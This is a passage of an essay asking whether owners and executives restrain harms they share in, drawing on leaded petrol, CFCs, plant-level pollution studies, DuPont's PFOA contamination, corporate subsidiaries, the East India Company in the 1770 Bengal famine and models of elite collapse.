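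The companies had alternatives to lead. Two months before his discovery, Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel when he arrived. General Motors could patent tetraethyl lead but not alcohol, which, as The Nation points out, anyone with a still could make. Lead also cost only about a penny per gallon of petrol. While the patent lasted, rivals couldn't legally make the additive, so the executives of General Motors and its partners couldn't truthfully say that somebody else would sell it if they didn't.

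Executives who sold leaded petrol could not avoid breathing the lead themselves. About 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. A national survey near the end of this period found that 99.8% of children aged from six months to five years had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American health officials now intervene at 3.5. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Concentrations of Lead in Blood* reports that the average child was above 10 whatever the family's income, although poor children had more. Wealth evidently reduced exposure, but few executives' children can have escaped it altogether. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that over 170 million living Americans had high exposure as small children, and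 that by 2015 lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points.

The executives knew that the concentrated additive killed workers, but they seem to have believed, or wanted to believe, that traces in the street were harmless. It would therefore be too strong to say that they knowingly poisoned their own families. Frank Howard of Standard Oil recalled that Midgley used to point out how much lead everyone already took in from food and water, and that this had seemed to settle the problem.

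Still, they had little selfish reason to find out. By 1920 the du Pont family controlled more than 35% of General Motors' shares. The family could expect about a third of the company's profit from the additive but, in a country of over 100 million people, less than a millionth of the lead. A du Pont who feared for his children might have paid a good deal to protect them, but probably not tens of millions of dollars a year, and certainly not over a danger that the company's own doctors called unproven.

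The restraint on leaded petrol came from outside the companies that sold it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times its natural amount of lead. Oil industry figures on his university's board then pressed his dean to get rid of him. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut other pollutants by 90%, and lead ruined the best device available for doing so, the catalytic converter. General Motors, which had sold its interest in the lead additive in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol. The need to protect the converters was enough to get lead out of petrol for new cars.

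Older cars could have kept burning leaded gasoline for many years, so the new Environmental Protection Agency prepared a second rule on health grounds. It gave the job to Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who had both just finished their training, largely because nobody else was free. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), they recall that a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job and that a congressman made him state his age for the record. The federal health department also opposed them, although its officials and their children breathed the same air. An environmental group won a court order forcing a decision, and the agency issued the rule in December 1973. A court set the rule aside, but a larger panel of the same court restored it in 1976. Industry witnesses had warned that as many as fifty refineries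 might close, but according to Bridbord and Hanson, one did.

The average level of lead in young American children's blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021).

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Midgley's other famous invention was a group of gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which he helped to develop in 1928 for use in refrigerators. They were safer than the gases then in use, some of which were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later also put CFCs in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields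 everyone on Earth from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

DuPont, the largest producer, said in the mid-1970s that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, and then spent more than a decade disputing the evidence. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants were cheap. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont looked for substitutes but cut back the research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

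In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above its station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries do the same. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

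The timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs suggests that the danger itself influenced the company. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop. The directors may have feared for their own health or other people's, but they also had commercial reasons to stop. CFCs made up only a few per cent of the company's sales, the Montreal Protocol already required deep cuts, and DuPont was well placed to sell the replacements.

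Substitutes for CFCs cost more. In 1986 DuPont said it could probably develop them within about five years, but that customers wouldn't pay for them while CFCs remained cheap. If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs, its competitors would have taken the business and the ozone layer would have benefited little. The Montreal Protocol bound those competitors too, and it restricted CFC trade with countries that didn't join so that they couldn't profit from everyone else's restraint.

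Governments had a far larger share of the loss than any company did. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that phasing down CFCs would cost the United States around $20 billion over the following decades. It valued the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at well over $1 trillion, even if no other country joined in. In Olson's terms, the United States, unlike DuPont, had an encompassing interest in the ozone layer. Shared danger mattered a great deal, but mainly through its effect on governments accountable to millions of people at risk.

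Shared harm can't explain why CFCs were restrained so much faster than lead. Lead reached nearly everyone, executives included, and the early warnings came from experts at least as eminent as Molina and Rowland. Yet fifty-one years passed between the Public Health Service's first warning about leaded petrol and the health rule of 1973, but only thirteen between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal treaty. A hole in the ozone layer was easier to show to the public than a slightly lower IQ. The United States also had no agency with clear authority over such dangers before 1970. DuPont could expect to make money from what replaced CFCs, while General Motors had rejected alcohol as an alternative to lead partly because it couldn't own it.

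## Evidence from pollution near the homes of executives and owners

Lead and CFCs harmed nearly everyone, but people next to a chemical plant take in far more of its waste than people two states away. Factory waste therefore allows a comparison between decision-makers who live close to the harm and those who live far away. A company may own plants in thirty towns while its chief executive lives in one. If having a stake restrains the people in charge, the plants near their homes should be cleaner than the others.

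In the United States, researchers can check this plant by plant. Larger factories must tell the Environmental Protection Agency every year how many pounds they release of each of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Companies report their own figures, though lying to the agency is a crime, and a total in pounds counts a weak poison the same as a strong one. But the inventory covers thousands of plants over decades.

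### Where the chief executive was born

Toxic releases are about 30% lower at plants near the chief executive's hometown, according to Li, Xu and Zhu (2025) in *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies*. An earlier draft, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, describes the method in detail and covers 6,120 plants belonging to 485 companies between 1992 and 2019.

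The researchers compared plants owned by the same company in the same year. Comparing different companies would be misleading, because a company with a green-minded board might both pollute less and choose a particular sort of chief executive. If a paint maker has plants in Ohio and Texas and a chief executive born in Ohio, a green-minded board or a bad year for sales would affect both plants, so neither could explain a gap in pollution between them. Ohio might have stricter rules than Texas, so the researchers also allowed for differences between states and between industries, and for the number of workers and chemicals at each plant.

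The company might still have picked an Ohioan because Ohio's regulators were already pressing it to clean up. To address this, the researchers looked at companies that replaced their chief executive with someone from a different state. Plants in the departing chief's home state then released about 50% more pollution, compared with other plants of the same company that had started at a similar level. Plants in the new chief's home state improved by a comparable amount. The increase is especially hard to explain another way, since companies don't replace a chief executive in order to pollute that person's home state.

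The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The draft put the main gap at 20% rather than 30%, so the figure presumably depends on how it was measured. Most of the pollution remains under either estimate. The average plant in the draft's sample released 246,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year, so a 30% cut would still leave the chief executive's old neighbours with 172,000 pounds.

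In a separate study, Andrikogiannopoulou, Ventouri and Yonker (2025) used the distance from each plant to the chief executive's birthplace and also found that releases fell at nearby plants. Companies could produce the same pattern by moving their dirtiest work elsewhere, so the researchers tested for this. They found that the plants created less waste, and that the companies neither shrank the plants nor shifted the pollution to other places.

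These results may not show the effect of a stake, because both studies measure where chief executives were born, not where they live. A chief executive from Ohio may have spent the last thirty years in Connecticut, where fumes from the Ohio plant will never reach him. He may simply be attached to the place. *Do Managers Give Hometown Labor an Edge?* (Yonker, 2017) found that when an industry hits hard times, plants near the chief executive's childhood home suffer fewer job and pay cuts, and the company is less likely to sell them. Exposure to pollution can't explain why those jobs are protected, but attachment explains both that and the cleaner air.

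Some chief executives will have parents or siblings near the plant, and others may want to be well thought of in their hometown. Still, the hometown studies are mostly evidence of a rather narrow concern for other people. In the earlier draft, the hometown gap was widest at companies with poor environmental records overall. The researchers interpret this to mean that the chief executives of these companies understood pollution well but did not reduce it elsewhere because of the cost.

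Shareholders seem to pay for the cleaner hometowns. The gap was wider at companies with weak corporate governance. It narrowed after a 2003 cut in the tax on dividends, at companies where the chief executive owned a lot of shares and so had more to gain from paying out profits. Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues likewise found the strongest effect where the chief executive's pay gave weaker incentives. However, the effect is stronger at companies short of finance in one study and at companies with plenty of cash in the other. To shareholders, a clean hometown is an executive perk. The chief executive can protect the town partly because the owners aren't watching closely, so better control by shareholders would weaken this restraint.

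### Head offices and local investors

Head office location is a better guide to exposure, since senior managers usually live within driving distance of the office, but it gives a weaker result.

Grant, Jones and Trautner (2004), in *Do facilities with distant headquarters pollute more?*, compared American chemical plants using toxic release figures for 2000. Plants with remote headquarters emitted more on average, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quantity of chemicals on each site and other influences on emissions. Among plants with remote headquarters, those in towns with more associations, churches and "third places" (places such as cafés where people meet outside home and work) emitted significantly less. Since the figures come from a single year, we can't tell whether people in such towns force plants to clean up or whether companies put their dirtier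 plants where people are less likely to complain.

*Organizational Characteristics and Environmental Outcomes* (2015) reports much the same for the 71 largest American chemical companies. Among their 1,400 polluting plants, distance from headquarters by itself had no apparent relation to how badly a plant performed. (A plant's place in the corporate structure did matter, with more hazardous pollution from subsidiaries further down.)

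Distance may still matter, because the same study found that sites far from headquarters were more likely to do polluting work at all. Suppose a company keeps its offices and laboratories near its managers and puts its solvent works 500 miles away. The solvent works may look ordinary when compared only with other solvent works, but the managers have still kept the pollution away from themselves. Grant and his co-authors also adjusted for the quantity of chemicals on site, which could hide part of the effect in the same way. However, a company may have innocent reasons to put a chemical works far from its offices, such as cheap land or a river to ship from.

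Plants with nearby headquarters were cleaner in states with strict environmental policies, but the policies made little difference to plants with distant headquarters.

Public reporting had a similar effect. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) followed thousands of plants after the Environmental Protection Agency added chemicals to the list they had to report. Plants close to their headquarters improved faster than others and made deeper cuts in particularly harmful emissions. One reason the researchers suggest is that senior managers belong to the community that reads the figures. Another is that head office can more easily send its experts to a nearby plant, which has nothing to do with managers' motives.

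Fear for their own health would have given these managers just as much reason to act before the figures were published, although some may have learned what they were breathing only when they had to compile the figures. Embarrassment is at least as good an explanation, and it depends on neighbours being able to find out about the pollution.

Owners can live near a plant too. In *Institutional Investors and Corporate Environmental, Social, and Governance Policies*, Kim, Wan and colleagues (2019) studied 3,907 institutional investors, such as pension funds, from 1994 to 2010. Plants released less toxic waste when investors within 150 miles owned more of the company. The relationship was stronger for local public pension funds and funds that invest on ethical principles, and where residents favoured strict environmental policy. Companies with more local investors were also more likely to receive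 shareholder proposals on social and environmental issues, and to have them withdrawn, which often means the company has agreed a compromise.

These investors might simply avoid companies that pollute their area. Kim and colleagues think this is less of a worry than usual because funds choose companies, not individual plants. The 150-mile radius is a bigger problem for the argument from stake, because most toxic releases do their worst damage much closer to the plant. A fund manager near the edge of that radius is in little danger from the pollution, but may well have clients who live beside the plant and a reputation in the region.

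### Local owners, toxic waste and greenhouse gases

All these studies concern pollution that is worst near its source. *Are Native Plants Green?* covers all manufacturing plants in the United States from 2010 to 2018 and looks at both their toxic releases and their greenhouse gases. Greenhouse gases gradually warm the whole planet wherever they are emitted, so their effect on an owner doesn't depend on how close the owner lives to the plant.

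The comparison relies on plants that were sold. Suppose a company in Dayton sells its foundry to one in Houston. The foundry still has the same neighbours and state regulators, so if its emissions change after the sale, the new owner is probably part of the reason.

Plants with local owners released fewer toxins. They were also less likely to report greenhouse gas emissions, but those that did report emitted more. Both differences were larger when the owner operated only in that state. The researchers conclude that local roots may make a company more responsible towards its neighbours but more indifferent to its effect on the world.

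We would expect this split if a personal stake restrains people only when a harm is near and quick. Suppose an owner's family of four lives in a town of 20,000 people, and the plant's toxic waste does $2 million of harm to the town each year. The family's share is $400. If the plant's greenhouse gases also do $2 million of harm, but spread over eight billion people, the family's share is a tenth of a cent, which is 400,000 times smaller, and much of that harm will come decades later.

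But $400 a year is a weak reason to install a $100,000 filter. Unless the owner's house is unusually close to the chimney, selfish fear of the waste explains little of why the plants are cleaner. The other 19,996 people in the town are a more likely reason, because the owner knows some of them and they can cause the owner problems. Some sit on the planning board or work at the plant, and their children go to school with the owner's. People in the town have no comparable reason to complain about carbon dioxide.

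One other explanation for the split is that controlling toxic waste takes energy. Companies often destroy poisonous vapour by burning it with natural gas, which produces carbon dioxide. An owner who cleans up the town's air this way may emit more greenhouse gas without caring any less about the climate.

Distant owners may also face more pressure about the climate than local ones. Lee, in *Assessment of the varying impact of internal motivation and external pressures*, studied 2,315 American plants from 2010 to 2016 and separated foreign owners from distant American ones. Plants emitted more greenhouse gas after passing from foreign to American owners, whether local or not, and the increase was greater when people in the foreign owner's country worried more about climate change. A German parent company, for example, may answer to German customers and voters. If so, the difference in greenhouse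 gas emissions between local and distant owners has less to do with how local owners feel than with the outside pressure on distant ones.

Brunel and Levinson (2021) write in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that the United States has led the world in regulating local air pollution but lagged behind on greenhouse gases. This difference in regulation can't explain the split alone, since the law applies equally to local and distant owners. But if nearby headquarters make plants more responsive to state policy, as the study of the 71 chemical companies suggests, then strict rules on toxins and lax ones on carbon would produce something like the observed pattern. Lee (2022) argues in a dissertation, *Corporate Pollution and Local Community*, that communities and regulators both concentrate on some kinds of pollution and miss others.

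The greenhouse figures also have a weakness, because most manufacturers have to report these emissions only above 25,000 tonnes a year. A plant that is less likely to report may therefore be one that emits less. If two plants emit 30,000 and 100,000 tonnes, the average among reporting plants is 65,000. If the first plant cuts its emissions to 20,000 and eventually stops reporting, the average rises to 100,000 even though total emissions have fallen. Comparing each plant with its own past reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the plants that improved most are the most likely to drop out of the data.

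I would still give *Are Native Plants Green?* more weight than the studies of hometowns, headquarters and investors, because it compares a local harm with a global one. Lee does too, but over a shorter period. Toxic waste does its harm both nearer and sooner than climate change, so we don't know from either study whether local owners cared because the harm was close or because it was quick. Studying a harm that is near but slow would help separate the two explanations.

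### DuPont and the tap water

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA leaked into the drinking water of the surrounding towns and slowly harmed people without their noticing. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to work out what the company's managers knew.

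By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and by the end of the decade DuPont knew that the chemical accumulates in the body and doesn't break down. In 1981 3M, which supplied the chemical, told DuPont that the offspring of exposed rats had developed eye defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbours.

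In 1984 DuPont quietly had employees collect tap water from their homes and from nearby public places, and the samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of nine business units met at headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, about 300 miles from those homes, to decide what to do. The medical and legal departments favoured giving up PFOA. A cheaper option was to destroy the waste in an incinerator, which would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The executives chose neither, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

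The argument from stake depends on the harm reaching the people who make the decisions, but in this case it reached the staff who collected the samples. They had some protection at work, because DuPont had set very low exposure limits for its staff, and the executives heard that the plant was meeting them. The memo on the meeting contains no such assurance about the townspeople.

Shapira and Zingales find no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo records a consensus that long exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, although it leaves out important facts. But when company scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure in 1991, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

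DuPont was sued, and a 2004 settlement paid for an independent panel of scientists. In 2012 the panel linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 70,000 people had been drinking water contaminated with PFOA. Doctors had diagnosed 3,500 of them with at least one of the six diseases, though some would have fallen ill anyway.

To judge whether DuPont's 1984 decision was good business, Shapira and Zingales put everything into 1984 dollars. They estimate the harm to local people's health at $369 million or more, and the cost of the incinerator, including running it, at about $19 million. For society, the incinerator was clearly worth the money. For shareholders, though, the relevant cost was the penalty. DuPont eventually paid around $1.1 billion, but nearly all of it in 2005 or later. At 1984 interest rates, the company could have covered its largest settlement,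 $670 million in 2017, by setting aside about $31 million at the time of the meeting. All the penalties together were worth only about $100 million in 1984.

Spending $19 million on an incinerator to avoid a $100 million penalty makes financial sense only if the chance of the penalty is above 19%. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty was $10 million, about half the price of the incinerator. Giving up PFOA would have risked about $1.1 billion in profits, so on these figures it would not have made financial sense even if the penalty had been certain.

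Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but there are good reasons to think it was low. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991 to chemical companies that had failed to report risks, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Shapira and Zingales also list four strokes of luck that led to DuPont's punishment. For example, a farming family called the Tennants, whose cattle had died, found a first-rate lawyer through a family connection, and West Virginia's highest court had just made it easier to sue over exposure to a poison. If each had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. I find this less persuasive than the amnesty, because almost any event looks improbable if we multiply the chances of the steps that led to it, and another family or lawyer might have exposed DuPont by a different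 route.

The same figures suggest that living nearby could have made a difference. The estimated harm comes to about $5,300 per resident, or $21,000 for a family of four. An executive who owned a ten-thousandth of DuPont would have borne only $1,900 of the cost of the incinerator. If he had lived beside the plant and known what the scientists later found, he could have voted for the incinerator out of self-interest. The baker with the old van keeps everything he saves, but a manager shares the savings with thousands of other owners, so a much smaller harm to himself can outweigh his share. This assumes that the executive's bonus and promotion didn't depend on the division's profits, and that he kept drinking the local water.

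Many people who drank the water took DuPont's side. The company was the biggest employer in the area, and one man asked the wife of a teacher who was suing it whether the couple would support his family if he lost his job. Diners walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in, and members of their church shunned them. Churches and meeting places may be associated with cleaner plants on average, as Grant and his co-authors found, but a close community can also unite to defend its employer.

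One case doesn't show how often companies behave like this, and much of the detail comes from a book by Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a fine reputation and enough money to prevent the pollution. That reputation lasted a long time. In its obituary of Richard Heckert, chief executive from 1986 to 1989, the Wall Street Journal remembered him for ending the production of CFCs.

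By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention to PFOA, nineteen of the twenty-nine members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage connecting the other ten with PFOA. They also searched for the executives who had sent or received the internal documents. The press had named only one of them in connection with PFOA, the chief medical officer Bruce Karrh, whose department had wanted to stop using the chemical.

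## Owners and managers who can move away or buy protection

The DuPont executives who kept using PFOA in 1984 met 300 miles from the people who were drinking it. Distance, money, time and legal structure can all insulate owners and managers from the harm their company does. Suppose a mining company keeps poisonous sludge behind a dam that is leaking into a river. One director lives in another state and never touches the water. A second lives on the riverbank but can afford bottled water and a deep well. The chief executive expects the leak to become serious in fifteen years and will retire in four. The shareholders own the mine through a subsidiary with few other assets, so if the farmers downstream sue, the subsidiary will go bankrupt and the parent company will lose little more than the mine.

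Distance, money and time protect owners and managers from their company's pollution, while legal structure protects them only from having to pay for the damage. But having to pay is often a company's main reason to protect strangers, so legal protection may harm people downstream more than the other kinds do.

### Executives who leave

Executives are more likely to leave a company when a polluting plant opens near its headquarters, which suggests that they want to avoid the fumes. *Toxic Emissions and Executive Departures* (Levine, Lin and Wang, 2023) covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, from 2000 to 2014. In an average year, about 12% of a company's executives left. The figure rose to about 16% when a plant that had to report toxic releases opened within a mile of headquarters.

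The study compared companies in the same city and year, so a city's decline can't explain the departures. The effect was about a third as large between one and two miles from the new plant, and it disappeared beyond two miles. Openings of plants that didn't have to report toxic releases had no such effect. Non-executive directors, who seldom work at headquarters, didn't leave any faster either. Pollution is the most likely reason for most of the extra departures, though a chemical works may also be noisier and uglier than a warehouse.

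Executives who moved to another company in the index tended to go somewhere cleaner, and their average income was more than a fifth lower. Levine and colleagues treat both findings cautiously because they could trace few of the leavers to a new job. Chief executives whose experience would be useful at many companies were more likely to leave than those who knew only one business.

So some executives feel a personal stake, and will apparently give up money for it. But the new plants belonged to other companies, so the executives couldn't order a clean-up, and leaving protected only themselves and their families. Their departure may even have made things worse for the neighbours. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain, and that those who would complain most effectively are often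 the first to leave. A regulator will probably return a call from the head of a large local employer, but she has no reason to call once she has moved away.

About 84% of executives were still there a year later, though, and they were no more likely than usual to leave in the following years. Some may not have known they were breathing polluted air.

### Layers of subsidiaries

A large company is usually a group in which a parent company owns subsidiaries, which may own others. Limited liability protects the parent from a subsidiary's debts much as it protects an ordinary shareholder. American courts make exceptions, for instance when the parent has used the subsidiary for fraud. But the more companies between the parent and a plant, the harder it is for an injured neighbour to prove the parent was responsible.

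In *Sweeping it under the rug*, Lee and Bansal (2024) tracked 1,186 polluting plants in 63 of the 67 largest American chemical groups from 2010 to 2019, weighting each plant's emissions by toxicity. Each added layer between a plant and its parent company was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. If that ratio held at every step, a plant four layers down would emit nearly four times as much as a similar plant that the parent ran directly.

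They also mapped 7,400 of the groups' sites, including offices and warehouses, to see where the polluting ones sat. After allowing for size, industry and location, they estimated that 14% of sites directly under the parent would be polluters, compared with 21% of those four layers down. In the raw counts, however, the share of polluting sites was the same three layers down as at the top, and only 64 sites were any deeper.

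Lee and Bansal think companies put factories below offices in their corporate structure partly to avoid liability, though there may also be ordinary reasons for doing so. They base this on the fact that the pattern depends on the law. Among groups with headquarters in states with strict environmental enforcement, the chance that a site polluted rose from 14% at the top of the structure to 34% four layers down. Among groups with headquarters in states with weak enforcement, the number of layers made almost no difference. Lee and Bansal acknowledge that they can't show cause, and that it may run both ways, since groups with dirty plants may add layers to protect themselves.

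A change in the law gives better evidence of cause. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make some parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Lower courts in parts of the country already followed a similar rule, so the decision gave new protection only to parents elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that the decision increased toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries by 5% to 9%. These subsidiaries invested less in equipment to control pollution, and they don't seem to have produced more.

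The ruling didn't change how much pollution people's lungs could tolerate, and no executive had to move because of it. The prospect of paying for those emissions had held them down, so they are evidence of the strength of liability rather than of shared fate. Removing liability altogether would presumably have a larger effect, because the subsidiaries themselves could still be made to pay after the ruling.

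### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company's investors were insulated from the harm it did to the people it governed. In 1765 this British trading company, owned by several thousand investors, obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring Bihar, home to about 30 million people. *People* (Bowen, 2009), a chapter on these investors, describes them as far removed from events overseas, although they took part in the company's decisions in London. About two thirds of them came from London and the surrounding region, according to *Era of gentlemanly capitalism secured jewel in the crown* (2006), a Times Higher Education review of Bowen's book. A letter from Calcutta typically took around six months to reach them.

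Poor harvests in 1768 and 1769 led to famine, and by the summer of 1770 people were dying across much of the province. In January 1770 the governor, John Cartier, had proposed cutting the land tax by about 7% in the worst areas. He dropped the idea ten days later because people were still paying the tax. That spring his council raised it by 10%. The council also helped pay for free rice in several towns, but in Calcutta and Burdwan the rice fed only about 3,000 people a day.

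In *Economic History of British India*, Romesh Chunder Dutt, a retired Indian official, quotes the council's letters to London. In September 1770 the council was "happy to remark" that tax collections had fallen less than it had expected. Two years later a new governor, Warren Hastings, reported that net collections in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine. He explained that the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". One method was to charge surviving villagers for the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

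Indian agents of the company's employees bought up grain to sell at famine prices, and forced farmers to part with the seed for their next crop. The directors in London indignantly called for the profiteers to be punished, but Dutt found no sign that the directors reduced the land tax. Dutt was a prominent critic of British taxation in India and had reason to choose damning passages, but he took them from the company's own records.

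Money could insulate people even from suffering very close to them. In a letter written that September and reproduced by the Country Dance and Song Society, an officer in Calcutta said that balls and concerts continued while people lay dead and dying under the windows.

Nobody knows how many died. Company officials estimated a third of the population, about ten million, and many historians have repeated the figure. Rajat Datta, a historian of Bengal's economy, puts the toll at about 1.2 million, and the demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible. There was no census, many officials rarely left Calcutta, and an empty village looks much the same whether its people fled or died. The steady revenue is another reason to doubt the ten million figure, since collecting as much tax as before from two thirds as many people would have been hard, even by force.

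In 1772 the company ran out of cash. A parliamentary committee blamed the shortage mainly on bills that the company's offices in India had issued in 1770. People in India, including employees who wanted to send their fortunes home, had paid cash there in return for a promise of payment in London. Too many of these bills fell due at once, and a banking panic in June 1772 made it harder to borrow. Bengal's tax revenue had held up, so the shortage was mostly not a delayed effect of the company's dependence on the taxpayers it had let die. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, calls the company a mismanaged institution that nearly bankrupted itself within a few years of starting to govern a province.

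The company's dependence on Bengal's farmers did have some effect later. A third of the farmland had gone to waste, by Dutt's account, and when the company auctioned the right to collect taxes for the next five years, the winning bidders pressed the farmers hard for money and still couldn't pay what they had promised. But this restraint was weak and came after the deaths. The company survived because Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 in return for more control over how it was run. The investors lost a good deal of money in the following years, but none of them starved because of the famine in Bengal.

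Adam Smith thought the East India Company was acting against its own long-term interest. As the ruler of Bengal, it would gain from the country's prosperity, but its merchant habits led it to prefer "the little and transitory profit of the monopolist" to a ruler's lasting revenue, he wrote in a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* reproduced on The Victorian Web. Its employees had even less reason to care about the country. Smith wrote elsewhere in the book that once an official had gone home with his fortune, an earthquake could swallow the whole country without affecting his interests. He blamed the system of government more than the character of the men.

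The politician Edmund Burke made a similar point to Parliament in 1783. He said India's earlier conquerors had settled there and expected their children to inherit the land, so they would suffer too if they ruined it. He called the English "birds of prey and passage", young men who made a fortune and left. In Olson's terms, the East India Company had replaced stationary bandits with roving ones. Burke was arguing for a bill to control the company and probably flattered the earlier conquerors, but his explanation only requires that they stayed, not that they were kind.

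### Elites who starve last

The geographer Jared Diamond extends this argument to whole societies in *Collapse* (2005). He argues that one reason societies sometimes fail to deal with a danger they can see is that the people in charge can escape the consequences, so they are likely to do what benefits them even if everyone else suffers. The Norse colony in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, and he thinks the chiefs' wealth eventually did no more than let them starve last. He contrasts rich Americans, who can live in gated communities and drink bottled water, with the Dutch. Rich and poor in the Netherlands live together on land below sea level, and after a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the country spent decades building better defences.

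*Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection by archaeologists, historians and other scholars, disputes several of Diamond's cases, including his account of the Greenland Norse. His cases also can't show that having an insulated elite is enough to destroy a society, because ancient Egypt had a thoroughly insulated elite and lasted for thousands of years. The more modest claim that insulated people have less reason to prevent a disaster is much easier to believe.

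*Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, a 2014 paper by Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay, uses a mathematical model to show how long wealth might delay an elite's own losses. The model has four variables: the numbers of commoners and elites, and the stocks of natural resources and accumulated wealth, which is easiest to picture as stored food. Only commoners work, turning nature into wealth, and each member of the elite consumes *k* times as much as a commoner.

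While the store is above a certain threshold, everyone gets a full ration, which for a commoner is just enough to live on. Below it, all rations shrink in proportion. If *W* is the size of the store and *T* is the threshold, then:

commoner's ration = *W*/*T* of what a person needs

elite's ration = *k* × *W*/*T* of what a person needs

Suppose *k* is 10 and the store has fallen to half the threshold. Commoners get half of what they need, while elites get five times what they need. In the paper's standard settings, the birth rate is 3% a year and the death rate is 1%, rising towards 7% as people starve. The commoners' death rate is therefore 4%, so their numbers fall by 1% a year while the elites' numbers still grow by 2%.

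The elites don't begin to starve until the store is down to a tenth of the threshold. If production stopped completely, consumption would drain the store at about 10% a year. With a constant population, the elites would begin to starve roughly 23 years after the commoners. If the elites consumed a hundred times as much as a commoner, the delay would be 46 years. Continued production would make it longer.

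Motesharrei and his colleagues ran the model for three types of society: one with no elites, one where workers and non-workers consume equally, and one with unequal consumption. The two more equal societies could settle into a steady state if they used nature slowly enough. Faster use led to cycles of growth and decline, and very fast use led to collapse. The unequal society could collapse in two ways. In one, a small elite grew until it consumed so much that the commoners starved. Nature then recovered, but nobody was left to work it. In the other, people used up nature. An unequal society could still survive if the inequality was moderate and birth rates were low enough.

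In the collapse scenarios, the elites felt the damage much later than the commoners, and the researchers suggest that this buffer lets elites carry on as usual while disaster approaches. The model can't test that suggestion because nobody in it makes decisions. The elites keep taking the same multiple of a commoner's ration even when they too are starving. The model shows that wealth can delay the harm, but historical evidence is needed to determine whether the delay explains why real elites fail to act.

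Other assumptions push the model towards collapse. The two classes never mix, elites contribute nothing, and prices don't rise as food runs out. People don't invent better ways to farm or change their habits as conditions get worse. The researchers also didn't fit the equations to records of any actual society. Newspapers reported the work as a NASA study, but NASA said it had neither commissioned nor reviewed it. HANDY is better read as a worked example of Diamond's argument than as independent evidence for it.

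### Bunkers and Mars

Some rich people are already paying for protection against the collapse of society. *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (2017), a New Yorker report by Evan Osnos, describes a disused missile silo in Kansas that a developer turned into fifteen storeys of underground flats. The flats had room for about 75 people, with enough food and fuel for five years. Other wealthy Americans had bought land in New Zealand, which is far from most likely wars.

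Five years of supplies would outlast many disasters. Riots and power cuts usually end within weeks, and a household that can isolate itself for two years could wait out most pandemics. After a nuclear explosion, radiation from fallout drops to about a hundredth of its early level in two days. Smoke from a large nuclear war might dim the sun for up to a decade, so a five-year store could run out. Even then, its owner would have a far better chance of surviving than most people. Global warming will last for centuries, but it is gradual and uneven, and people with money can keep moving to cooler places.

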